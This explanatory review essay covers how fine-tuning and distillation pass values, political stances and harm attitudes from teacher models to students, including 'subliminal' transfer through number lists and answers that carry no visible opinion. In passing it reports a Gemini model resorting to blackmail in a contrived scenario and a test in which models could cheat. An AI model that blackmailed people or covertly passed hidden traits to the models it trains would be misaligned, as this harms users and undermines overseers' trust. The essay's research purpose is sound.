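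$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of an answer in tokens. Bhatia and colleagues describe the resulting drift as "minimal to no" change. These are their figures for UltraFeedback, in points, with the changes in support, neutral and oppose in that order:

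| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 / −5 / +1 | +7 / −13 / +6 | +11 / −10 / 0 |
| Immigration | +11 / −10 / 0 | +2 / −12 / +10 | +18 / −17 / −1 |
| Climate change action | +20 / −18 / −1 | +1 / −10 / +10 | +27 / −24 / −3 |

"Minimal" fairly describes some of these changes, but not a rise of 20 or 27 points in support for action on climate change. SimPO also raised support for immigration by 18 points, more than the 15 points Llama 3B gained from SFT on Alpaca. With only 50 questions per topic, a change of 5 points could easily be chance, but the largest changes are less likely to be. It is safer to say that UltraFeedback changed values less than WildChat did.

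Neutral answers became less common in all nine cases. GPT-4 may have given refusals low ratings for not following the user's instructions, which would have undone some of the caution that student models learn from ChatGPT's answers, but the team didn't test this. The algorithm affected which answers replaced the neutral ones. With PPO and SimPO, almost all the replacements were supportive, whereas with DPO most were opposed on immigration and climate change.

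Bhatia and colleagues explain the smaller effect by a low "value gap", meaning that the chosen and rejected answers usually take much the same stance. They measured the gap as the distance between the two answers' stance probabilities, $p_w$ and $p_l$:

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_s \big(p_w(s) - p_l(s)\big)^2}$$

The distance between the two answers' stances is 0 when they match and about 1.41 when one answer clearly supports the topic and the other clearly opposes it. It was very small for most pairs in both datasets. DPO's loss has little effect on features that both answers share, so most of these pairs probably do little to change a model's stance. But a small number of pairs with a large distance could still shift it if the preferred answers mostly took the same side.

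### Pairs that take opposite sides

To find out whether preference optimization can change values at all, the team built a dataset with a wide gap between the chosen and rejected answers. They took 9,453 prompts from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF and had Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B write two answers to each, one supporting a position and one opposing it. One version of the dataset always marked the supporting answer as chosen, and the other always marked the opposing answer as chosen. The table gives the results on immigration for the Llama 3B model already trained on WildChat.

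| Method | Change in support, supportive answers chosen | Change in opposition, opposing answers chosen |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 | +8 |
| DPO | +53 | +46 |
| SimPO | +15 | +2 |

(The paper's text gives the 46 points as a change in support, but its full results show that they are a change in opposition.)

DPO can therefore change a model's position a lot when the pairs disagree. Bhatia and colleagues add that DPO strengthens a stance the model already favours and moves the model only partway towards a stance it doesn't favour. Their results for Qwen3-4B mostly fit that account, but those for Llama 3B don't. On six of the 11 topics, Llama shifted further towards opposition than towards support in the reversed experiment, and on abortion its opposition rose by 90 points.

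PPO does not always preserve what SFT taught, either. When the team started from a model trained on Alpaca and rewarded answers expressing opposition, PPO raised opposition to immigration by 37 points and to progressive economic policy by 54. The paper reports identical changes for Llama and Qwen in this experiment, so at least one set must be a copying error, and it is unclear which model the figures describe.

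Some of the differences between methods may come from their learning rates, which control how far each update moves the weights. Compared with the rate for PPO and SimPO, the rate was 20 times higher for DPO and 40 times higher for SFT. These rates follow common practice, so the results are a fair guide to what developers usually get, but weaker evidence about what each algorithm could do.

The paper also seems to have the role of DPO's $\beta$ backwards. It says that a smaller $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its reference, but the loss implies the opposite. An answer's score is $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. For the chosen answer to lead by two points, which corresponds to an 88% preference, the two log-ratios must differ by

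$$\frac{2}{\beta} = \begin{cases} 20 & \text{if } \beta = 0.1 \\ 4 & \text{if } \beta = 0.5 \end{cases}$$

With a smaller $\beta$, the model has to move further from its reference to reach the same preference. Bhatia and colleagues report that their runs with different values of $\beta$ supported their description. This might be because $\beta$ also multiplies the gradient, so a larger $\beta$ could move a model faster early in training.

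*Digital Pantheon* (2026), a project that trained a 27-billion-parameter model to speak for political parties, treats $\beta$ in the usual way, as the strength of the pull towards the reference model. It also gives DPO more credit than SFT for the model's values. *Digital Pantheon* reports that SFT taught the model to say "we will" in a party's voice, but that the model returned to neutral, encyclopedic answers under hostile questioning. DPO directly lowered the probability of those neutral answers. Each DPO training pair set a partisan answer against a neutral or opposing one, so the two answers differed widely in values, unlike those in most UltraFeedback pairs.

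### What happens to a mixture of opinions

Real datasets usually contain several opinions in unequal amounts. In October 2026, a team led from Kyoto University (Liu, Xu and colleagues, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*) tested how these proportions affect a model. They used American survey questions that the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, answer differently. They reworded each training question 25 times and built 11 versions of the data, raising the share $p$ of answers from the first group from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

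They trained three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters along five paths. Every path began with SFT. One stopped there, and the others continued with DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several answers to the same question and training favours those that score above their average. Here an answer scored well if it matched a target, which was the first group's answer with probability $p$. On the longer paths, every stage before the last used evenly balanced data.

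Let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the numbers of questions on which the trained model picks the first and second group's majority answer. The agreement score is

$$\text{Agr}(p) = \frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

and the amplification score measures how far the model goes beyond the imbalance in its data:

$$\text{Amp}(p) = \begin{cases} \text{Agr}(p) - p & \text{if } p > 0.5 \\ p - \text{Agr}(p) & \text{if } p < 0.5 \end{cases}$$

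For example, after SFT on data with 60% Democratic answers, Llama 3.1 8B had an agreement score of 0.72, so its amplification score was 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12. With 40% Democratic answers, its agreement score was 0.26 and its amplification score was 0.40 − 0.26 = 0.14.

Much of this amplification is expected because the scoring counts only the model's most probable answer. Suppose the 60% of answers that are Democratic are spread at random over the reworded questions. About 85% of the original questions will then have a Democratic majority among their 25 versions, so a model that learned every question's proportions perfectly and always gave the likelier answer would score about 0.85. When Liu and colleagues compared full probability distributions instead, amplification fell on every path, most of all for SFT, but it didn't disappear. Anyone who sees only the model's most likely answer still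 gets the larger imbalance.

The table shows amplification scores in points, averaged over the three models and three pairs of groups (by party, education and religion). The highest possible average is 25.

| Training path | Questions covered in training | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | 16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | 4.4 | −10.3 |
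| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | 12.9 | −8.8 |

On political questions absent from the training data, models still moved towards the group with more answers in the data, but by less than the data's imbalance. Adding general task data didn't stop the amplification. Training models to write out their reasoning before answering mostly stopped it, and their agreement with each group then closely followed that group's share of the data.

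### Which later training removes a preference

Open developers often start from a model that someone else has trained on a commercial model's answers. Liu and colleagues tested whether further training can remove a preference from such a model. They used SFT to train 11 copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on a different mixture of data. The copies' answers ranged from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. They then trained each copy further on all 11 mixtures.

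Whatever the model's starting preference, a second round of SFT on a mixture between 40% and 60% Democratic brought it back to equal agreement with both parties. DPO on balanced data left most of the original preference in place. The entirely Republican model became neutral only when the chosen answer was Democratic in 70% of the pairs.

GRPO never made that model neutral, even when the target was the Democratic answer every time. The reason lies in how GRPO turns rewards into updates. The model writes eight answers, and the weight on answer $i$, which has reward $r_i$, is

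$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

If all eight answers in a group are the same Republican answer, they all get the same reward, so every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from them. A model that gives the Democratic answer 1% of the time will produce at least one in only about 8% of groups. SFT avoids this problem because the training data contain the missing answer, and its loss is largest on answers to which the model assigns low probability.

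Paths that combined DPO and GRPO were generally worst at removing a preference. With DPO followed by GRPO, four of the 11 Llama models, five of the 11 Qwen models and eight of the 11 OLMo 2 models (open models from the Allen Institute) did not become neutral with any final mixture. Yet this path amplified new imbalances least, so a method that adds little bias may also be poor at removing existing bias.

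Step size may again be a factor, since the learning rate for SFT was 40 times that for DPO and GRPO. A DPO run with larger steps might have removed more of the positions learned through SFT. Even so, a developer who uses typical settings shouldn't expect a balanced preference dataset to cancel them.

When later training reversed a model's preference, the new preference was also fragile. When the team halved the weight changes from the second of two training stages, Llama models that had gone from Republican to Democratic switched back on 59% of their answers, and those that had gone the other way switched back on 48%. Where both stages had favoured the same party, at most 1% of answers switched. Some of what the first round of SFT taught therefore seems to remain, hidden by the later preference.

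### Evidence from Gemini

These experiments used small models, and few developers of large commercial models publish their intermediate versions. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, a 2026 post on the AI Alignment Forum, is an exception. The company's interpretability team applied only SFT, with Gemini's own data, to the base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. It then compared the resulting models with the released ones, which had also gone through reinforcement learning.

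The two versions of each model scored much the same on all the tests, which covered moral dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and a programming task in which the model could cheat. The team also examined answers to 50,000 real user prompts. They had not expected the versions to be so similar, and warned against applying the result to other model families.

The tests in Google DeepMind's post measured safety behaviour, not opinions on subjects like immigration. Readers also objected that the post gave no scores for the base models without SFT, so it can't separate the effects of SFT and pretraining. They added that Gemini's reinforcement learning may do little for safety, in which case a company that puts more effort into that stage could get a different result.

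A follow-up post by the same team, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, is more informative about teachers. The team took 10,000 requests from the SFT data of Olmo 3, another Allen Institute model, and trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on different teachers' answers to them. Because the requests stayed the same, the teachers can be compared in a way that Alpaca and WildChat don't allow.

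The study covered three traits of Gemini: it sometimes refuses to believe that the year is 2026, sometimes resorts to blackmail in a contrived scenario, and expresses distress when users keep telling it that it is wrong. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers in the training data, the student model doubted the date and blackmailed people much as Gemini does. Both traits were much weaker when the answers came from the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1, or from Olmo's original data. Distress depended more on which requests were in the data than on which model answered them.

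In 734 of the 10,000 examples, an answer mentioned a date. Deleting these obvious examples had almost no effect on the student's confusion about the year, but replacing Gemini's answers in them with Olmo's removed it. The researchers don't know why. The student may generalize from milder examples that remain in the data, or it may infer from Gemini's other answers what kind of assistant it is meant to be and adopt the confusion as part of that character. If political caution behaves the same way, developers who deleted ChatGPT's refusals from their data in 2023 may have reduced that caution less than they thought, and replacing the refusals with another model's answers might have worked better.

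### What pretraining has already set

Bhatia and colleagues deliberately excluded pretraining from their study, but two other studies suggest that it matters a good deal. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score each model gave to every possible one-word answer. Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while Gemma-based models gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "friends". One developer had trained a reward model on each base with the same preference data, and the Llama version scored "Freedom" highest while the Gemma version scored "Love" highest.

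The difference was already present in the probabilities that the Llama and Gemma models gave to these words before anyone turned them into reward models. Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models on identical data with identical settings, and found that the difference was hard to remove. If this holds for other datasets, a reward model trained on GPT-4's ratings will combine GPT-4's preferences with those of its base model, and PPO will pass on the mixture. However, these results come from one-word answers and may not extend to positions on subjects such as immigration policy.

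In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) classified the political positions in samples of three open models' training data, then asked the models about 239 policy statements from European voting guides. Across eight policy issues, the models' positions correlated with those in their training data at 0.88. The link was already present in most of the base models and persisted after post-training.

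The political balance of Olmo 3's training data differs sharply between stages. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1 in its main pretraining data, 6.3 to 1 in its SFT data and 4.5 to 1 in its DPO data. But political documents of either kind made up only 2.6% of the SFT sample, compared with 6% of the pretraining sample.

These results are easier to reconcile with those of Bhatia and colleagues than they first appear. Ceron and colleagues calculated the data's position on each issue only from documents that took a side, whereas the largest change Bhatia and colleagues found was in how often a model takes a side. Pretraining could largely determine which side a model favours when it takes one, while SFT determines how often it does so. That can't be the whole explanation, because training on Alpaca raised support for immigration without making neutral answers any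 rarer. But SFT could also change a model's positions substantially without changing the correlation across the eight issues, for example by halving the strength of every position.

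## Transfer through data that contain no opinions

Bhatia and colleagues traced students' stances to training examples about contested topics. In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a student can also acquire its teacher's preferences from data with no visible connection to them, such as lists of numbers. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the study in 2026. A developer therefore may not be able to keep a teacher's politics out of a student by deleting every example that touches on politics.

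### A favourite animal learned from numbers

The main experiment uses two copies of the same model, one as the teacher and one as the student:

1. The researchers give the teacher a standing instruction such as "You love cats. You think about cats all the time."
2. They ask it to continue lists of random numbers, such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
3. A program discards every answer that contains anything but numbers and separators.
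4. The researchers fine-tune the student on the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

The student, one of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, named owls more than 60% of the time when its teacher favoured owls, compared with about 12% otherwise, according to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 lists and Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B. With Qwen's usual instruction, which gives the model's name and maker, the share of answers naming wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% in the best setting they tried. When they left that instruction out of the test, the same student named wolves only 12.9% of the time.

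Nief and colleagues attributed subliminal learning to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Other results are evidence against this explanation. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* found the effect with every size of add-on, given a suitable learning rate and enough data. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced it in a small model without LoRA.

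### Why a shared base model seemed necessary

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the result. Suppose the teacher and the student start from the same weights, and one small training step towards loving owls moves the teacher's weights by $\Delta$. On any input, even a list of numbers, the teacher's output then changes by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how much each output depends on each weight. Now train the student for one small step to bring its output on that input closer to the teacher's. If the loss is the squared difference between the outputs, the student's weights move in the direction $J^{\top}J\Delta$. To see whether the two steps point the same way, multiply them:

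$$\Delta \cdot (J^{\top}J\Delta) = \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's, whatever the input. Since the teacher's step increased its preference for owls, a small enough step in the student should increase the student's preference too, or at worst leave it unchanged. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different $J$, so the product is no longer a square and can be negative. The theorem covers only one small step on the teacher's full outputs, so it guarantees nothing about ordinary fine-tuning on sampled text.

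Early experiments mostly fitted this picture. Cloud and colleagues found reliable transfer when the teacher and student shared a base model (in Nature Asia's example, both were GPT-4.1), but not between unrelated models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a more detailed explanation. An instruction to love cats shifts the model's internal activity in a roughly constant direction, which also slightly changes the numbers the model writes. A student trained on those numbers learns the shift, and the love of cats with it. Undoing the learned shift removed more than half of the effect. In an unrelated model, the direction that represents cats affects numbers differently, so that model learns much less from the teacher's numbers.

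This seemed to make subliminal learning a minor concern for open models trained on GPT-4's output, since LLaMA and Mistral don't share GPT-4's starting weights. If shared starting weights were necessary, GPT-4 could influence a model like Zephyr only through content that a careful reader could find and remove. The original Self-Instruct experiment was an exception, because GPT-3 learned from its own output.

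### Numbers from an unrelated model

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues showed that shared weights help a great deal but aren't necessary for transfer. They repeated the number experiment with Pythia and OLMo, two families of small open models made for research, using many combinations of teacher, student and training settings. They also trained control students on numbers from models with no special preference for any animal, and counted the students that gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control did.

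| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

In tests of transfer between Pythia and OLMo, 774 students beat every control, while chance alone would produce more than 229 only one time in 20. The transfer is therefore real, but small even among the students that showed it. Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after such long training that the student had become worse at ordinary language.

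Part of the signal was simply how often each number came first in the teacher's lists. Tang and colleagues counted these frequencies, then filled new lists with numbers drawn at random in the same proportions. The random lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer between copies of the same model in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo.

A preference can pass between models in more ways through ordinary text than through numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that preferences can cross between different models when the requests cover a wide range of subjects, as they do in most instruction datasets. Researchers can use a method from *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* to give a student a chosen trait by selecting which ordinary preference pairs to include in DPO training. A developer who filters a preference dataset with a reward model is also selecting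 pairs, so the filter might pass on a preference that no single pair reveals.

### Opinions from test questions

Liu and colleagues also tested whether opinions can pass through ordinary tasks. They trained pairs of Llama 3.1 8B models to favour opposite groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. Each of these teacher models then answered 5,000 questions from one of three standard tests: MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) or WinoGrande (choosing which of two words fits a sentence). None of the questions asked for an opinion. The researchers trained three smaller models on each teacher's answers and gave those smaller models the opinion survey.

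If $S^+$ and $S^-$ are the students of two opposed teachers, the preference gap is the difference between their agreement scores:

$$\Delta_{\text{pref}} = \text{Agr}(S^+) - \text{Agr}(S^-)$$

A positive gap means that the students differ in the same direction as their teachers. The average gap was positive for every student model, every test, every pair of groups and every way of training the teachers. These are the averages in points, with the gap between the teachers for comparison:

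| Model | Questions covered in the teachers' training | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers (Llama 3.1 8B) | 62.8 | 29.2 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The students picked up between 2% and 9% of their teachers' difference on the covered questions, and between 3% and 13% on the others. Llama did not clearly pick up more for being in the same model family as the teachers, since OLMo's gaps were at least as large.

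When Liu and colleagues retrained their opinion models with different random seeds, agreement scores typically varied by 1 to 8 points, so a gap this small in any one pair of students would mean little. Each average covers 45 pairs, though, so if the students varied about as much as the opinion models, chance could explain Qwen's gap but probably not the other two.

It is also uncertain whether the students learned opinions. When the researchers reversed the order of the survey's numbered options, the opinion-trained models usually favoured the opposite side, so they had partly learned to prefer certain option numbers. On WinoGrande, which also has numbered options, two opposed teachers could differ by as much as 65 points in how often they answered "1". A student that copied this habit would seem to have changed its views. Direct copying of numbers can't be the whole explanation, because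 the gaps also appeared with MMLU, which has lettered options, and GSM8K, which has none. But the students may still have learned a preference for certain positions in a list rather than a view about religion or politics.

The teachers' answers were also poor training data, so few developers would choose such a teacher. The WinoGrande answers were little better than guesses, and Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 68.9% to 29.6% on average after distillation.

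### Harm avoidance from science answers

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, used only correct answers. They wrote 22 short scenarios, each ending in a decision between accepting and avoiding harm, and trained two copies of Qwen3-32B as teachers, one towards the harm-accepting endings and the other towards the harm-avoiding ones. They tested both on ManagerBench, in which a model acting for a business must choose between reaching its goal and avoiding a stated risk of injury to people. The harm-avoiding teacher took the safer option in 56% of the ManagerBench scenarios and the harm-accepting teacher in 25%. The two teachers' scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly differed.

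Both teachers then wrote step-by-step answers to science and mathematics questions. Tang and Yen kept a question only if every version of the teacher had answered it correctly, so the two datasets had the same questions and only correct final answers. They trained separate copies of each student model on the two datasets. The students got better at science questions, as intended, but also moved towards their teachers' attitudes to harm. Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 59% of scenarios after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and in 31% after learning from the harm-accepting one. For Granite 4.1 8B, an IBM model from a different family, the figures were 52% and 28%. Training on answers from the unmodified Qwen3-32B gave results in between, at 46% for Qwen2.5-7B and 45% for Granite.

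The two teachers were 31 points apart, so the students reproduced roughly three-quarters or more of the difference, far more than in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Tang and Yen's students were larger and learned from full explanations, whereas a student trained on MMLU saw only a letter for each question. No one has tested which of these differences matters.

### Divergence tokens

To find what carried the attitude, Tang and Yen looked at the exact places where the two teachers would have written something different. Schrodi and colleagues had earlier introduced this idea for number lists. Take an answer that teacher $A$ wrote, and at each position $t$ give both teachers the same preceding text $w_{<t}$. The token $w_t$ is a divergence token if it is $A$'s most likely next token but not teacher $B$'s:

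$$\arg\max_v \pi_A(v \mid w_{<t}) = w_t \neq \arg\max_v \pi_B(v \mid w_{<t})$$

Only about 2% of positions were divergence tokens, and most of the words look harmless, such as "how" and "spread" in the harm-accepting teacher's answers and "outcome" in the other teacher's. A list of banned words wouldn't catch them, because the same word can be a divergence token in one sentence and not in another. In the harm-accepting teacher's answers, "how" was a divergence token 35% of the time.

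Tang and Yen trained new students on the same answers but left the divergence tokens out of the loss. As a check, they trained others leaving out an equal number of random positions instead. The table shows the gap in harm avoidance, in points, between the two teachers' students.

| Positions left out of the loss | Qwen2.5-7B | Granite 4.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 23.5 |
| Random positions | 27.1 | 26.1 |
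| Divergence tokens | 19.6 | 9.5 |

Leaving the divergence tokens out of the loss removed 29% of Qwen's gap and 59% of Granite's, with no significant loss of accuracy on science questions. These few tokens have a disproportionately large effect, but much of the gap remains without them, possibly because the student still reads them as context and learns to write what follows. If a teacher chooses an unusual word, the rest of the sentence may change too, and those later tokens stay in the loss.

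The method also needs two known teacher models that differ in one chosen way. A developer with a dataset from GPT-4 has no copy of GPT-4 with different values for comparison.

### Rewriting and later training

Developers may not be able to erase a teacher's traces by having another model rewrite its answers. Tang and Yen used each of the three untrained student models as the rewriter and kept only answers that were still correct. In all nine combinations of rewriter and student, the harm-avoiding teacher still produced the more harm-avoiding student. Qwen's gap was still about 17 points after Ministral 8B, a small model from the French company Mistral, rewrote the answers. It was about 27 points after Granite rewrote them, almost the same as before.

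The rewriters also influenced the student, seemingly without removing the teacher's influence. Training Qwen on the unmodified teacher's answers lowered its harm avoidance by 14.5 points from its level before any distillation when Ministral had rewritten them, and raised it by 18.6 points when Granite had. The choice of rewriter therefore changed the student's harm avoidance by 33 points, more than the choice between the two specially trained teachers had.

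Later preference training helped more. Tang and Yen ran DPO with a public set of safety preferences on students of both the harm-accepting teacher and the unmodified one. Harm avoidance rose in all the students, but those of the harm-accepting teacher still scored lower, by 12.8 points for Qwen (down from 14.6) and 7.0 points for Granite (down from 16.6). This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that DPO leaves much of an existing preference in place. Supervised fine-tuning on the same safety requests instead cut harm avoidance to below 8% in every student and made them comply with many more harmful requests.

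### Transfer through a teacher's scores

A teacher can also influence a student without writing any of its training text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers, and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each next token. Training then brings the student's probabilities $\pi_S$ closer to the teacher's $\pi_T$, usually by reducing this sum over all possible tokens $v$:

$$\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_S \,\|\, \pi_T\big] = \sum_v \pi_S(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)}$$

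The sum is large when the student gives high probability to tokens that the teacher would rarely write.

Tang and Yen's teacher models also passed on their attitudes this way, though less strongly. With scores from the harm-avoiding teacher, Qwen avoided harm in 35.8% of scenarios, compared with 28.4% with scores from the harm-accepting teacher. For Granite, the figures were 42.5% and 33.4%.

Tang and colleagues tested the method with teachers that had a strong preference for bears, and removed any text that mentioned bears. The preference still passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, which included Pythia, OLMo and Qwen models. Much of the signal was explicit in the probabilities that the student learns to match, because the teacher assigns one to the word "bear" at every position, even if the word never appears in the text. In a version of the loss that used only the teacher's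 ten most likely tokens, removing animal names sharply reduced transfer. Almost none remained when a smaller Pythia model taught a larger one.

Alpaca and UltraFeedback contain text and ratings but no token probabilities, so this route doesn't apply to them. It matters more for developers who use open teachers such as Qwen3, because they can run the teacher themselves and read its probabilities for any text.

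Preference labels are closer to what GPT-4 supplied for UltraFeedback. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) found that a biased judge's choices between number lists could shift a student model's favourite animal. However, the results were uneven, and the judge and student were copies of the same model.

### From trained teachers to GPT-4

In all these experiments, researchers gave the teachers the trait they wanted to trace. GPT-4 also has leanings, but they are mixed with thousands of other habits. Cloud and colleagues acknowledged that favourite animals and trees are simplistic traits, and that more complex ones need further study.

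The strength of a teacher's trait is also a poor guide to how much of it a student will learn. Tang and Yen repeated their experiment with two versions of Mistral Small as teachers. These differed by 27 points in harm avoidance, almost as much as the Qwen teachers, but they influenced their students less, and the Granite students barely differed. Tang and Yen didn't identify the cause.

The attitude also did not extend to every kind of safety. On two tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, students of the harm-accepting teacher did not differ consistently from students of the harm-avoiding teacher. In a test of tool use, students of the harm-accepting teacher more often chose a forbidden tool when its name was openly harmful, but the results were less consistent when the same tool had an innocent name. Even if GPT-4's mathematics answers make a student more cautious in one setting,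 they may not change how it answers a question about immigration.

No one has yet run such an experiment on a dataset that GPT-4 wrote. Alpaca and its GPT-4 version would suit one because they contain the same 52,000 requests. Researchers could delete every example about a contested topic from both, train a student on each, and compare the students' value profiles. Existing results leave a wide range of possible outcomes. If the two teachers differed by 10 points in their support for immigration, their students would differ by less than 1 point at the rates Liu and colleagues found on covered questions, but by 7 to 9 points at the rates Tang and Yen found with the Qwen teachers.

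## What released models show, and other explanations

Tang and Yen chose their own teacher models, so they knew what each student model had learned from. Outsiders rarely know this about a released model, because most developers don't name their training data and a model's answers about who made it are unreliable. Evidence of inheritance among released models therefore has to come from comparing them with one another.

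### The comparisons that would show inheritance

If two developers train the same base model on answers from different teachers, the finished models should differ in their values. If they train different base models on one teacher's answers, the models should become more alike. Suppose that a model's score on some value, such as support for immigration, is a sum:

$$v_{b,t} = \mu + \alpha_b + \tau_t + \varepsilon$$

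Here $\alpha_b$ is the effect of the base model $b$, $\tau_t$ is the effect of the teacher $t$, $\varepsilon$ is what is specific to one model, and $\mu$ is what all the models have in common. Researchers can estimate $\tau_t$ only by comparing models that had different teachers, so testing more models doesn't help unless their teachers differ. If every model supports immigration to about the same degree, the cause lies in $\mu$. It could be a teacher or web text that all the developers used, or annotators with similar views.

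Researchers have made both comparisons in small experiments. Bhatia and colleagues trained one base model on either Alpaca or WildChat and got two different value profiles, though the datasets differed in their requests as well as their answers. Tang and Yen found that students from two model families were more cautious after learning from a harm-avoiding teacher than from a harm-accepting one. *Asking Back* (2026) trained small students from three families, including Qwen and OLMo, on conversations with a Llama teacher that had been given one of two conversational habits. Both habits became more common in all three families, though by different amounts. The two habits had no wording or sentence structure in common, so the students probably learned more than a few phrases.

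No published survey seems to have compared the values of released models in these ways. The surveys from 2026 group models by developer, family or country, but not by teacher.

### A shared political lean

The idea that ChatGPT's politics had spread to other models dates from early tests of chatbots. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chat models from companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba. Each model took each test ten times. On the Political Compass Test, whose two scales run from −10 to 10, the models averaged −3.69 on economics (left of centre) and −4.19 on social questions (libertarian). They also scored left of centre on most of the other tests, but most of them came out as moderates on the Nolan Test.

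Rozado suggested that ChatGPT might have passed its preferences to the other models through training data it had written, but doubted this explanation. It would be surprising if all 24 models had used such data, or enough of it to determine their politics. ChatGPT also leaned left in tests soon after its release, and it had no earlier ChatGPT to learn from. Its lean must have come from something else, such as web text or OpenAI's contractors, and the same kind of cause could have affected other companies' models directly.

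Five base models scored close to the centre, but this is weak evidence that the lean comes from post-training, where teachers have most of their influence. Random answers also score close to the centre, and the base models often answered incoherently. On average, 42% of their replies contained no usable answer, and when Rozado checked a sample by hand, the automatic reading was right only 56% of the time. If a base model had the same economic lean as the chat models but answered at random 60% of the time, it would score about 0.4 × −3.69, or −1.5, and the lean would be easy to miss. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) again found base models near the centre on such tests, but three other methods showed a very mild left lean.

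In Rozado's study, GPT-4 failed to give a valid answer 33% of the time, mostly because it said it had no political preferences. OpenHermes 2.5, a Mistral model trained largely on GPT-4's answers, failed less than 1% of the time. Teknium had filtered refusals out of the data, so the student didn't acquire its teacher's habit of saying it had no political preferences.

Rozado also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 into a left-wing model and a right-wing one, each on more than 30,000 pieces of text. These came from magazines, books and answers GPT-3.5 had written from the chosen side. The two models moved in opposite directions on the tests. A developer's instructions to the teacher can therefore matter more than the teacher's usual opinions.

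Political tests have become less useful for tracing inheritance because nearly all models now get similar results. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites a study that placed 96.3% of models in the libertarian-left quarter of the Political Compass. At that rate, two unrelated models would both land there 93% of the time ($0.963^2$), so a student landing in the same quarter as its teacher is almost no evidence of inheritance. Fine-tuning can also shift the scores, even when its purpose isn't political. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) compared base models with versions fine-tuned on eight datasets, only some of them political, and found significantly different average scores.

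*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* also describes a competing view, that models reflect their creators' ideology, with Chinese models favouring centralized government and Western ones liberal democracy. Such differences are more informative than a lean that all models share, but they follow the developer's country, and a Chinese developer may well have used an American teacher model. Kimi, for example, sometimes called itself Claude but gave the Chinese government's position on Xinjiang.

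### Nearly identical answers

Models have more room to differ on open-ended requests than on political tests. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,000 such requests from WildChat and tested more than 70 models on 100 of them, with 50 answers per model to each. They turned every answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the cosine similarity of pairs of answers:

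$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

A score of 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction. The average similarity between two different models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81, and their descriptions of a line of iPhone cases shared phrases such as "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a page about success.

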